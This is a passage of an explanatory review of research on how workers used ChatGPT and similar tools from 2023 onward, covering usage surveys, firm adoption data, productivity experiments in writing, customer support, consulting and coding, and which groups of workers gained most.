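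In mid-2024, 53 percent of messages were unrelated to work, and a year later the share was over 70 percent. Work messages also increased over that year, but more slowly than private ones. If that trend had already begun in 2023, work may have made up half or more of all messages that year. This is a guess, because the early users were also a different group. The later shift may also be overstated, because the data covers only the consumer version and would no longer include workers whose employers bought them business accounts.

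WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record what they wrote. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 37,845 Australian conversations in it, which run from April 2023 to July 2025. Most were related to work, and in most of them the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as text or code, rather than answer a question. Writing was the largest topic, and translation was the most common single request. Greetings, role play and personal reflection became more common over time, which fits the shift toward private use in OpenAI's data.

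The finding that most use was for work needs some caution. Ma and colleagues counted academic and other "productivity-oriented" requests as work, so a student's essay falls in the same category as a lawyer's memo. People who seek out a free research website are also unlikely to be typical users. The published shares cover more than two years, so they are only a rough guide to the first year.

The Danish survey separates work use from private use more clearly. In the first version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard report that 72 percent of those who had used ChatGPT had used it at work, and most of this group also used it in their free time. The other 28 percent had used it only privately, even though they all had jobs for which it was suited.

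The sources agree best about writing. It was the most common purpose in work messages to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025, and the largest topic in WildChat. When Bick and colleagues asked American workers in late 2024 which tasks generative AI had helped with most in the past week, writing came first by a wide margin. These are the shares of users who ranked each task first or second:

| Task | Share of users at work, percent |
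|---|---|
| Writing communications | 39.5 |
| Administrative tasks | 25.6 |
| Interpreting, translating or summarizing | 22.7 |
| Searching for facts or information | 18.0 |
| Developing new ideas | 13.2 |
| Coding software | 12.9 |
| Documentation or detailed instructions | 12.7 |
| Support with customers or coworkers | 10.5 |
| Data analysis | 9.1 |
| Tutoring | 4.4 |

Search was probably less useful in 2023 than this table suggests. GPT-3.5 made up facts more often than later models, and most users of the free version could not search the web with it. By 2024 and 2025, seeking information was one of the three main topics in ChatGPT. Together with writing and practical guidance, such as how-to advice and teaching, it made up nearly 80 percent of conversations.

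Programming accounted for only a small share of ChatGPT messages, yet software developers used ChatGPT more than any other occupation in the Danish survey. Both can be true because developers are a small part of the workforce. Many also had coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, whose suggestions appear inside programming software and are not recorded in ChatGPT's logs. AI tools may therefore have had a large effect on developers despite programming's small share of chats.

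Chat logs are an even poorer guide to which industries used the tools. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that software can classify the text of a conversation but usually can't identify the user's job. Over 15 percent of the messages in OpenAI's study fell under editing written material, a task that the US government database lists only for occupations with 2.4 percent of workers. Most of these users presumably had other occupations and were editing as one step in preparing reports, contracts or research papers. Finding out which occupations use chatbots therefore requires asking workers.

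### Comparing 2023 with later years

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 American workers in August and November 2024. Of these, 26.5 percent said they used generative AI for their job, about 23 percent had done so in the past week, and 9 percent had done so every workday. Use at work ranged from 58 percent in information services to 15 percent in leisure, accommodation and other services. Among broad occupation groups, use was highest in computing, management, and business and finance, at just over 40 percent each. Among blue-collar and personal service workers, it was roughly 15 to somewhat under 20 percent.

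The exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues predicted this pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 across these groups. Managers used generative AI more than the ratings implied, and office and administrative staff used it less. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used it during only 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all working hours in November 2024. The share was very likely lower a year earlier.

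They contrast their results with the BTOS, in which they say 5.4 percent of firms had adopted generative AI. The Census Bureau had asked about AI of every kind, so the real contrast was even greater.

By May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job. For their 2026 study, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow." More than a fifth of workers used it in over 80 percent of detailed occupations, but only about 15 percent of occupations had rates above 70 percent. Among tasks, the rate was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61 percent, and was zero for driving trucks and collecting samples from patients. The pattern was much the same in Denmark in 2023, but the rates were lower.

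About 79 percent of American software developers used generative AI for work in 2025–26, the same as the share of Danish developers who had tried ChatGPT by early 2024. Among financial advisors, the share was 80 percent in the United States, against 34 percent in Denmark two years earlier. The countries and survey questions differ, but the American question is stricter because it counts only use for work. Chatbots could evidently help with financial advice, which suggests that the low Danish figure was due more to the tools and rules of 2023 than to the job itself. Humlum and Vestergaard suspected at the time that employers' restrictions were part of the reason.

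Comparing later BTOS figures with those from 2023 overstates the growth in firms' AI use, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. The Bureau had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" but now asks about AI in any business function, which includes writing emails. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Under the old wording, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, according to Allen. That puts it at a little under 10 percent just before the change, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 3.7 percent of September 2023.

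The new survey also confirms that firms and workers can give different answers about the same workplace. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some firms had workers who used AI without formal adoption, and others had adopted it but had no workers using it for their tasks. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

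If the new wording had been used in September 2023 and had raised the figure by the same proportion as in 2025, about 7 percent of US businesses would have reported using AI. That is still a small minority, and it includes firms whose AI was older than ChatGPT.

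## How much did AI tools improve work in the early experiments?

In most of the early experiments, people worked faster with AI, and graders often preferred the results. Professionals needed 40 percent less time for short writing tasks with ChatGPT, and consultants completed a set of product development tasks about 25 percent faster with GPT-4. Results like these made the forecasts of 2023 look plausible, and Acemoglu based his estimate on two of the studies. But researchers mostly chose tasks that suited the tools, and one of those two studies describes software that a single company introduced in 2020.

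### Short writing tasks with ChatGPT

Writing was probably the main use of chatbots at work in 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested this use with 453 college-educated professionals recruited online that January and February. About four in ten were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff.

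Each person did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that were typical of their occupation, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second one. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Participants received $10, plus a bonus of up to $14 for good work. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

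On the second task, the comparison group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took about 11 minutes (40 percent) less. At that rate, a worker could write two-thirds more documents in an hour. The average grade rose by 18 percent, from about 3.8 to 4.5. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of the people with access didn't use it and 10 to 20 percent of the comparison group did.

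Most participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment let ChatGPT do nearly all the writing. A third said they handed in its first answer unchanged. Just over half said they edited it, but on average they kept working for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not earn better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output, which was also graded. The experiment therefore mainly measured how well GPT-3.5 could write a generic document by itself.

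The writing tasks needed little checking because they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. They were designed this way partly because checking every answer could have used up the budget for graders. In MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expects smaller time savings in real jobs because "you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts."

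In follow-up surveys, people who used ChatGPT in their real jobs seemed to find it useful, though less so than in the experiment. Two months after the experiment, 42 percent of those who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the other participants. At two weeks, users rated its usefulness in their jobs at 3.7 out of 5, down from 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of nonusers said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company's products or customers.

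### Customer support before and after ChatGPT

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer support agents and estimated that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14 percent. The journal version (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) estimates a 15 percent gain among 5,172 agents. Unlike the writing experiment, the study covers people doing their real jobs for months.

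The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small businesses that used a large company's software. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. It also linked to the company's technical documents. The company introduced it mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT.

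Agents got access at different times, partly because only two trainers ran the introductory sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered timing for a difference-in-differences comparison, and the estimated gain depended heavily on the method. Agents who later received the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Adjusting only for date and location gives a gain of 24 percent. Comparing agents with their own earlier work and allowing for their growing experience lowers the estimate to 15 percent, an increase from 1.97 issues an hour to about 2.27.

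The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes, from 43 minutes, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed, so the extra speed did not seem to worsen service. Managers had some say in who received the tool first, which could have biased the result. A pilot in which the company gave the tool to a random half of about 50 workers showed similar gains, but records of the pilot's comparison group are missing.

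The study is good evidence that a specialized tool worked at one company, but weak evidence about general chatbots. The tool's developer built it on GPT-3 and trained it further on customer support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. ChatGPT used a newer, better model in 2023 but had not been trained on how a particular company's best agents solved its customers' problems, so the gain from using it in the same job could have been higher or lower than 15 percent.

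A later experiment with a newer model found much smaller gains. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an assistant, built on Alibaba's own Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, roughly five seconds out of nearly eight minutes, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

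The effect was small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4 percent, still well below the 8.5 percent at the American company. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to differences in how long agents spent identifying the customer's problem, which was the main task the assistant helped with. This takes about 36 seconds on Taobao, but it took up most of a 40-minute session at the American company.

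### Two consulting tasks, one of them chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports perhaps the most informative experiment of the year, because it also tested a task on which the researchers expected AI to fail. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which employed three of the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing instructions for it.

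About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as thinking up ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

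| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, scale of 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed, percent | 82 | 91 | 93 |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct answer, percent | 84 | 71 | 60 |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: quality of argument, scale of 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With GPT-4, consultants completed 12 percent more of the shoe tasks and reached the last one 25 percent sooner. They also finished the brand case faster, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Graders who did not know the correct answer still found their recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The consultants who received training got the brand case wrong most often.

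The most quoted figure from the working paper, a rise in quality of "more than 40%," is less solid than the others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) report 30 to 34 percent in the journal version. The gain was 17 to 19 percent when GPT-4 graded the same answers, and 36 to 39 percent when design students with footwear experience graded them.

The percentage also depends on the grading scale. If the original grades had run from 0 to 9 instead of from 1 to 10, the same improvement would have been about 41 percent. A percentage gain in graded quality, including the 18 percent in the writing experiment, is therefore not an equal gain in economic value.

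Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed that experienced professionals could not reliably tell when to distrust GPT-4, even in their own field. Their experiment can't show how often AI helps consultants and how often it misleads them, because they tested and revised the tasks beforehand until GPT-4 did well on one set and badly on the other. They also had only one task of the second kind.

Later experiments confirm that AI helps with business problems that suit it. Alex Imas describes two in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026. In an experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) found that tools using GPT-4 improved product ideas, whether people worked alone or in teams. Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults in Argentina, and those with an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model,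 scored much higher than those without one.

### Coding assistants

The largest early gain came from GitHub Copilot. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 56 percent and more than doubled output per hour on the task.

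This estimate is very uncertain. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21 to 89 percent. The task also suited the tool. The instructions called the server a "toy," and 12 automatic tests showed the programmers when they were done. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so they had little reason to write code that others could easily maintain. Peng and colleagues did not examine the code's quality. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

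According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI and programming, this figure became the most repeated productivity figure in the field, but every later test on a broader population found a smaller gain. One such test, with programmers at the Australian bank ANZ, found a gain of 42 percent.

Trials inside companies are more useful because developers were doing their normal work. Imas reports that Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). However, the share of successful builds (the step that turns code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

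*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis and colleagues, 2024) found that Google developers with AI needed about 21 percent less time for a task. That corresponds to about 27 percent more output per hour, almost the same as the gain in pull requests. But *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), another workplace trial, is one of only two studies that Coupé and Wu classify as finding no significant effect. On this evidence, a gain of about a quarter is a better guess for 2023 coding assistants than a doubling, and some teams probably gained less.

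The most surprising result came from a 2025 experiment, described by Imas, in which software developers took 19 percent longer to do tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which did not exist in 2023.

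Sixteen people are a small sample, and coding tools have improved greatly since then. But the experiment gives strong reason not to apply results from a toy web server to experts who maintain a complicated program. It also gives reason to doubt workers' estimates of their own time savings. After the experiment, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. The freelancers in the first Copilot trial underestimated their gain, putting it at 35 percent when the measured saving was 56 percent.

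### Lawyers, doctors and shopkeepers

Evidence from other professions is thinner and more mixed. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found that AI helped law students on an exam. But exam questions supply facts that practicing lawyers have to find themselves. In medicine, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a large language model improved doctors' diagnoses. This is the other study that Coupé and Wu classify as finding no significant effect.

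Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) went beyond single tasks and measured business results. They gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. Imas reports that after five months the assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. The owners had to judge and carry out its advice themselves, so their results depended on more than the quality of the advice.

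Online retailers had more success. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran seven experiments between the fall of 2023 and the summer of 2024. According to Imas, customer service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2 percent. These are among the few early results based on customers' purchases rather than graders' scores or completion times. Some of the increase may have come at the expense of other sellers.

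### An average of 7 or 17 percent

Coupé and Wu's estimate of a 17 percent gain per task is the best available summary of this research. It is lower than most of the famous results. Of the 45 studies they covered, 20 report a percentage gain in the abstract, and these gains average about 33 percent, roughly twice Coupé and Wu's estimate.

In 41 of the studies, 1,161 results could be expressed as percentage changes. Five out of six of these results were positive, but they varied widely. The simple average was 26 percent and the median was 15 percent. The preferred estimate, 16.7 percent, comes from a method that gives more weight to precise results and allows for similarities between results from the same study.

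Part of the average may reflect publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. A small study usually needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If the small studies that find little stay unpublished, the remaining ones exaggerate the gain. Coupé and Wu tested for this by relating each result to its standard error, a measure of how imprecise it is:

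$$\text{estimated gain} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{standard error}$$

Here $b_0$, the gain expected from a perfectly precise study, was 7.4 percent. Using the square of the standard error instead gave 16.7 percent, the same as without any correction.

Coupé and Wu prefer the second version because researchers conventionally switch to it once the first shows a nonzero effect. They conclude that publication bias is not a major factor. That is too confident, because the first version fits their data better by the criterion they used to choose their weighting method. The average gain could plausibly be from 7 to 17 percent.

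The average gain also varied with what researchers measured, from 22.5 percent for speed or the amount produced to 8 percent for quality. The quality gain is not statistically different from zero, but the difference between the two averages could also be due to chance.

Thirteen of the 45 studies are about coding, though programmers make up a far smaller share of the workforce. The 17 percent average therefore covers only the tasks researchers chose to study, and the average across all work is probably lower.

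### What the experiments left out

Researchers need tasks that are short, easy to explain and easy to grade, and chatbots tend to do well on such tasks. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that they needed work that anonymous people could do online from written instructions. Real assignments are often vaguer, and part of the job is finding out what the client or boss wants. None of the early experiments drew its tasks at random from an ordinary working week, which would have been the fairest test.

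Checking the output can use up much of the time saved. In the writing experiment, ChatGPT saved 11 minutes per document, so a worker who then spent 11 minutes verifying names, dates and figures would have saved no time, though the style might have been better. In the brand case, checking GPT-4's recommendation properly meant reading the interviews and comparing them with the spreadsheet, which was most of the original task. The consultants saved time partly because they did not check thoroughly.

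The experiments also measured only part of the job. If a developer writes code for 10 hours in a 40-hour week, the 56 percent time saving from the first Copilot trial would free 5.6 hours, or 14 percent of the week. The 21 percent saving at Google would free about 5 percent.

Some of that time may become work for other people. When developers submit 26 percent more changes, their colleagues have 26 percent more to review, unless the changes are smaller. *Vibe Coding* cites the 2024 DORA report, which is based on a survey of tens of thousands of developers. By then, most people expected AI to make individual developers more productive, but the speed and stability of organizations' software delivery were already getting worse. A survey like this can't prove that AI was the cause.

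Working faster is also worth less if demand for the work doesn't grow. When a support agent can help 15 percent more customers per hour, the number of customers who need help with their accounting software doesn't rise as a result. Noy and Zhang think cheaper programming could greatly increase demand for software, but they are less sure that demand for advertising could grow as much.

Experiments can also miss benefits and harms that take time to appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used the assistant remained more productive than before even during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it. Shen and Tamkin (2025), cited by Imas, instead found that software engineers learned less with AI help, in a study of 52 engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due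 to chance, and scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others.

Some omissions may make the gains look too small. People in the writing experiment had only just signed up for ChatGPT, and two-thirds of those who received it had never used it before. With practice, they might have found better uses for it. Experiments lasting an hour or a month also can't capture any gains from companies reorganizing work around the tools. These omissions matter less for 2023 itself, because few workers had much practice and few companies had reorganized their work.

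### Work that nobody tested

The studies that Coupé and Wu describe cover software, customer support, consulting, advertising, design, law, medicine, tutoring, data analysis, office work and several kinds of writing. Almost all of it takes place at a screen. None of the early experiments described here measured the effect of a general-purpose AI tool on the main work of these industries:

- farming, forestry and fishing
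- mining and energy supply
- construction
- factory production
- trucking, shipping and warehousing
- hotels and restaurants
- shops with physical premises
- cleaning, hairdressing and other personal services

The Kenyan trial is a partial exception because the businesses could have been of many kinds, but the assistant advised their owners rather than doing the work. Procter & Gamble is a manufacturer, but the employees in the experiment there developed products rather than making them.

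Researchers sensibly started with other industries, because exposure ratings or reported use of AI were low in many of these industries. ChatGPT could still have saved a restaurant owner some time on menus and letters to suppliers, but nobody measured the effect on the restaurant.

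## Which workers gained most?

When researchers gave people an AI tool, the weakest and least experienced usually improved most. At one company, novice and low-skilled support agents resolved 34 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant, while experienced agents barely gained. But most workers in 2023 had to start using ChatGPT on their own, and in Denmark men and workers with slightly higher pay did so more often. A group with large gains per user can still fall behind if few of its members use the tool.

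### Writing, customer support and consulting

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality between strong and weak writers. Everyone did a first task without ChatGPT, and some then used it for a second. In the comparison group, the correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41, so people who wrote well the first time tended to do so again. In the ChatGPT group, it was only 0.14. People with low first grades gained one to two points on the seven-point scale, while people with high first grades stayed about where they were. Both strong and weak writers saved around 10 minutes with ChatGPT.

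In customer support, the gap in speed narrowed too. In the 2023 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported the 34 percent gain for novice and low-skilled agents and a minimal effect on experienced and highly skilled ones. For a later version, they ranked agents by their speed, the share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction before they got the assistant. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour. The top fifth resolved no more per hour than before, they resolved a slightly smaller share of their issues, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

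New agents initially resolved about 1.8 issues an hour. Those with the AI assistant reached 2.5 an hour in two months, compared with 8 to 10 months for those without it. Newer agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit.

Rankings by past performance can mislead, because some agents at the bottom were having a bad few months and would have recovered without the assistant. If luck alone explained the result, the best agents should have got worse after the assistant arrived, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds. Luck is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a moderate gain for everyone combined with some luck could produce a similar pattern. The results by experience are more reliable, because luck doesn't determine how long someone has worked at a company. After adjusting for skill, agents with less than a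 month's experience resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain.

In the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the weaker half of the consultants improved by about 43 percent with GPT-4 and the stronger half by 17 percent, according to the review of earlier research in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Percentages exaggerate this contrast a little because weak performers start from lower scores. For example, if the weaker half scored 4 out of 10 without AI and the stronger half scored 5, the gains would be 1.7 and 0.9 points, a ratio of about 2 instead of 2.5. The review also reports that Copilot had larger effects on less experienced developers in the three company trials by Cui, Demirer and colleagues.

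### Better habits, or the same answer for everyone

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI assistant passed on the practices of better workers. Its training favored the best agents' chats, so novices who got stuck saw roughly what a good colleague would have written, while the best agents mostly saw suggestions that matched what they already did.

Several findings support this. After they got the assistant, weaker agents changed their wording more than stronger ones, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Gains were largest on relatively rare problems, which agents have had little chance to learn about. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who followed the fewest, although agents who follow advice may differ in other ways. When the assistant went down, the remaining gains were larger among agents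 who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

In the writing study, most participants handed in ChatGPT's text almost unchanged, so their grades clustered around the tool's own level, about 4.5 out of 7. This raised weak writers' grades but didn't necessarily improve their writing skills. Someone who would have scored 6 alone could save time with ChatGPT but had no reason to expect a better grade.

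Bunching near a performance ceiling can't explain all of the customer support results. Agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions on average, so they were not all sending the same text. The best agents' service also got worse, whereas a ceiling would only have stopped it from improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an easy answer. Ni and colleagues also found signs at Taobao that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

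The small decline among the best agents could matter later, because the developer uses their chats to train the assistant. If these agents stop writing their own answers, future versions will have fewer good new solutions to suggest.

### Kenyan businesses and student debates

The pattern reversed among the Kenyan business owners whose GPT-4 assistant had no significant effect on average. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) split the 640 owners by how well their businesses had done beforehand. With the assistant, the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse and the stronger half about 15 percent better. The typical owner was 26 and had a college degree and a year in business, and the firms ranged from fast-food restaurants to poultry farms.

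The loss is more certain than the gain. Otis and colleagues measured both in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary from one business to another:

| Businesses | Effect of the assistant | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The interval for the stronger half includes zero, so these owners may not have gained at all. But there is good evidence that the assistant affected the two halves differently, because the interval for the difference between them excludes zero.

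In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the assistant's advice explains the difference, and suggests that it came from which advice owners chose to carry out. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and choosing well among them probably takes the same judgment that makes a business successful.

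*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes a debating contest among 142 students at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for short one-on-one debates on questions such as rent control. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recorded debate.

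ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2 percent on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with merit scholarships scored 11.8 percent higher with it, while other students scored 1.5 percent higher. With ChatGPT, the scholarship holders used more credible evidence, made stronger arguments, and improved their rhetoric and rebuttals. The other students improved significantly only in clarity.

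The 11.8 percent estimate is uncertain because only about 21 of the students had scholarships. But the results are in the same direction when Roldán-Monés measures ability by the first round of debates, with only the top half of students gaining from ChatGPT.

### When AI narrows gaps and when it widens them

AI seems to narrow gaps between weaker and stronger workers when its output can serve as finished work, and to widen them when people must select from it, adapt it or act on it. In the writing experiment, ChatGPT's text could be used unedited, so weak writers could benefit without knowing why it was good. The Kenyan business owners had to choose a suggestion and carry it out, and the debaters had to pick out sound evidence and use it against a live opponent.

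Roldán-Monés offers much the same explanation but overstates the contrast by saying that support agents pasted in the AI's answers more than 80 percent of the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured 38 percent, which suggests that agents used judgment too. Customer support is better seen as an intermediate case, because the suggestions were ready to send but agents still had to recognize the bad ones.

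A British experiment, *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), comes closer to testing the explanation because the same people did several kinds of task. In July 2023, 1,041 adults improved a badly written email, assessed how persuasive two essays on a universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The group encouraged to use ChatGPT got higher grades on all three tasks. Relative to the average, its grades were more equal for the email and the difficult text, but less equal for the essays, where there was no single right answer. This fits the explanation, though three tasks are too few to establish it.

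How much workers gain may depend on their skill with AI as well as their skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University spent three days learning about language models. Some used only the free version of ChatGPT, and others used books, videos and other ordinary sources. ChatGPT improved test results on average. Students' grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but their ability to write good prompts and check the answers did. Those who were poor at this gained little or did worse. Students rated this ability themselves, so the measure is rough.

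Software development doesn't fit neatly into either group. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers. The company trials had the opposite result. Code from an assistant may look finished, but someone still has to judge whether it suits the rest of the program.

### People with more and less education

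Most of these experiments compared people in the same occupation, such as consultants with other consultants. Employers had already selected these workers for similar abilities, so a smaller performance gap among them does not show that AI helps people without a degree catch up with graduates.

In a British experiment, Haslberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually reduced differences within occupations but not between occupations or levels of education. Younger people also gained more than older people. However, Cruces and colleagues note that in later work on the experiment, people with more education did no better than others even without AI, so ChatGPT had no education gap to close.

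Cruces and colleagues designed an experiment to compare people with different levels of education. In late 2025, participants in Argentina had to answer an email from a boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, using a report with text, a figure and a table. One group had at most a high school diploma or had completed less than half of a further degree, and the other had completed more than half.

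Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. Access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1 raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, which left a gap of:

$$0.548 + 0.834 - 1.242 = 0.140$$

AI closed about three-quarters of the score gap between more and less educated participants. Scores in the AI groups still varied widely, so the gap did not shrink merely because everyone reached the maximum. Chat records show that both education groups got a lot of help from AI, but the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized the work somewhat better.

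Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but still 0.200 lower than more educated participants who had used it. People who had relied heavily on AI did well on these questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task themselves.

This is strong evidence that AI can narrow an education gap on one task, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2023. GPT-4.1 did not exist then, and the researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand. An office worker using the free version of ChatGPT would have had to supply the facts and check a less reliable answer.

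### Who used ChatGPT in Denmark

In experiments like these, researchers provide the tool, so the results can't show who would have used it otherwise. The best evidence on that comes from *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked the Danish survey to official records of each person's work and pay.

Younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used ChatGPT for work. Among otherwise similar people in the same occupation, someone 10 years older was about 7 percentage points less likely to have used it, and someone who also had 10 more years in the occupation was another 6 points less likely.

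Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Differences in age, experience, earnings and wealth explain only about 2 of those points. Among men and women who worked at the same workplace and did similar tasks, the gap was still 12 points.

Users had also earned slightly more than nonusers in 2022, before ChatGPT could affect their pay, even though they tended to be younger and less experienced, and such workers usually earn less. Among workers of the same age, experience, sex and wealth, those who earned twice as much were about 6 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT.

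Workers' opinions of ChatGPT explain little of the difference in use between men and women. Both thought it could halve the time for a little over a third of the tasks in their occupation, though women were less certain. Of the workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task but did not plan to use it, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Men and women differed more in these barriers than in their opinions, with women mentioning training more often and men more often mentioning employers' rules and confidential data.

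Humlum and Vestergaard point out that workers' stated need for training may partly reflect reluctance to try something new, since ChatGPT requires no technical skill. People who had already tried the tool were less likely to report this need. Telling workers how much time they could save did not get them to use ChatGPT, even though women responded more strongly than men to this information. Training or permission from employers might have worked better, but the survey did not test either.

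### How a group can gain more per user and still fall behind

At a hypothetical company, novices each write 10 reports a week and veterans each write 12. A chatbot lets a novice write two more reports a week and a veteran one more. If everyone used it, the gap would halve to one report. But only 20 percent of the novices use it, compared with 60 percent of the veterans, so the average gap grows to 2.2 reports.

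| Average reports per week (invented) | Novices | Veterans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the chatbot | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
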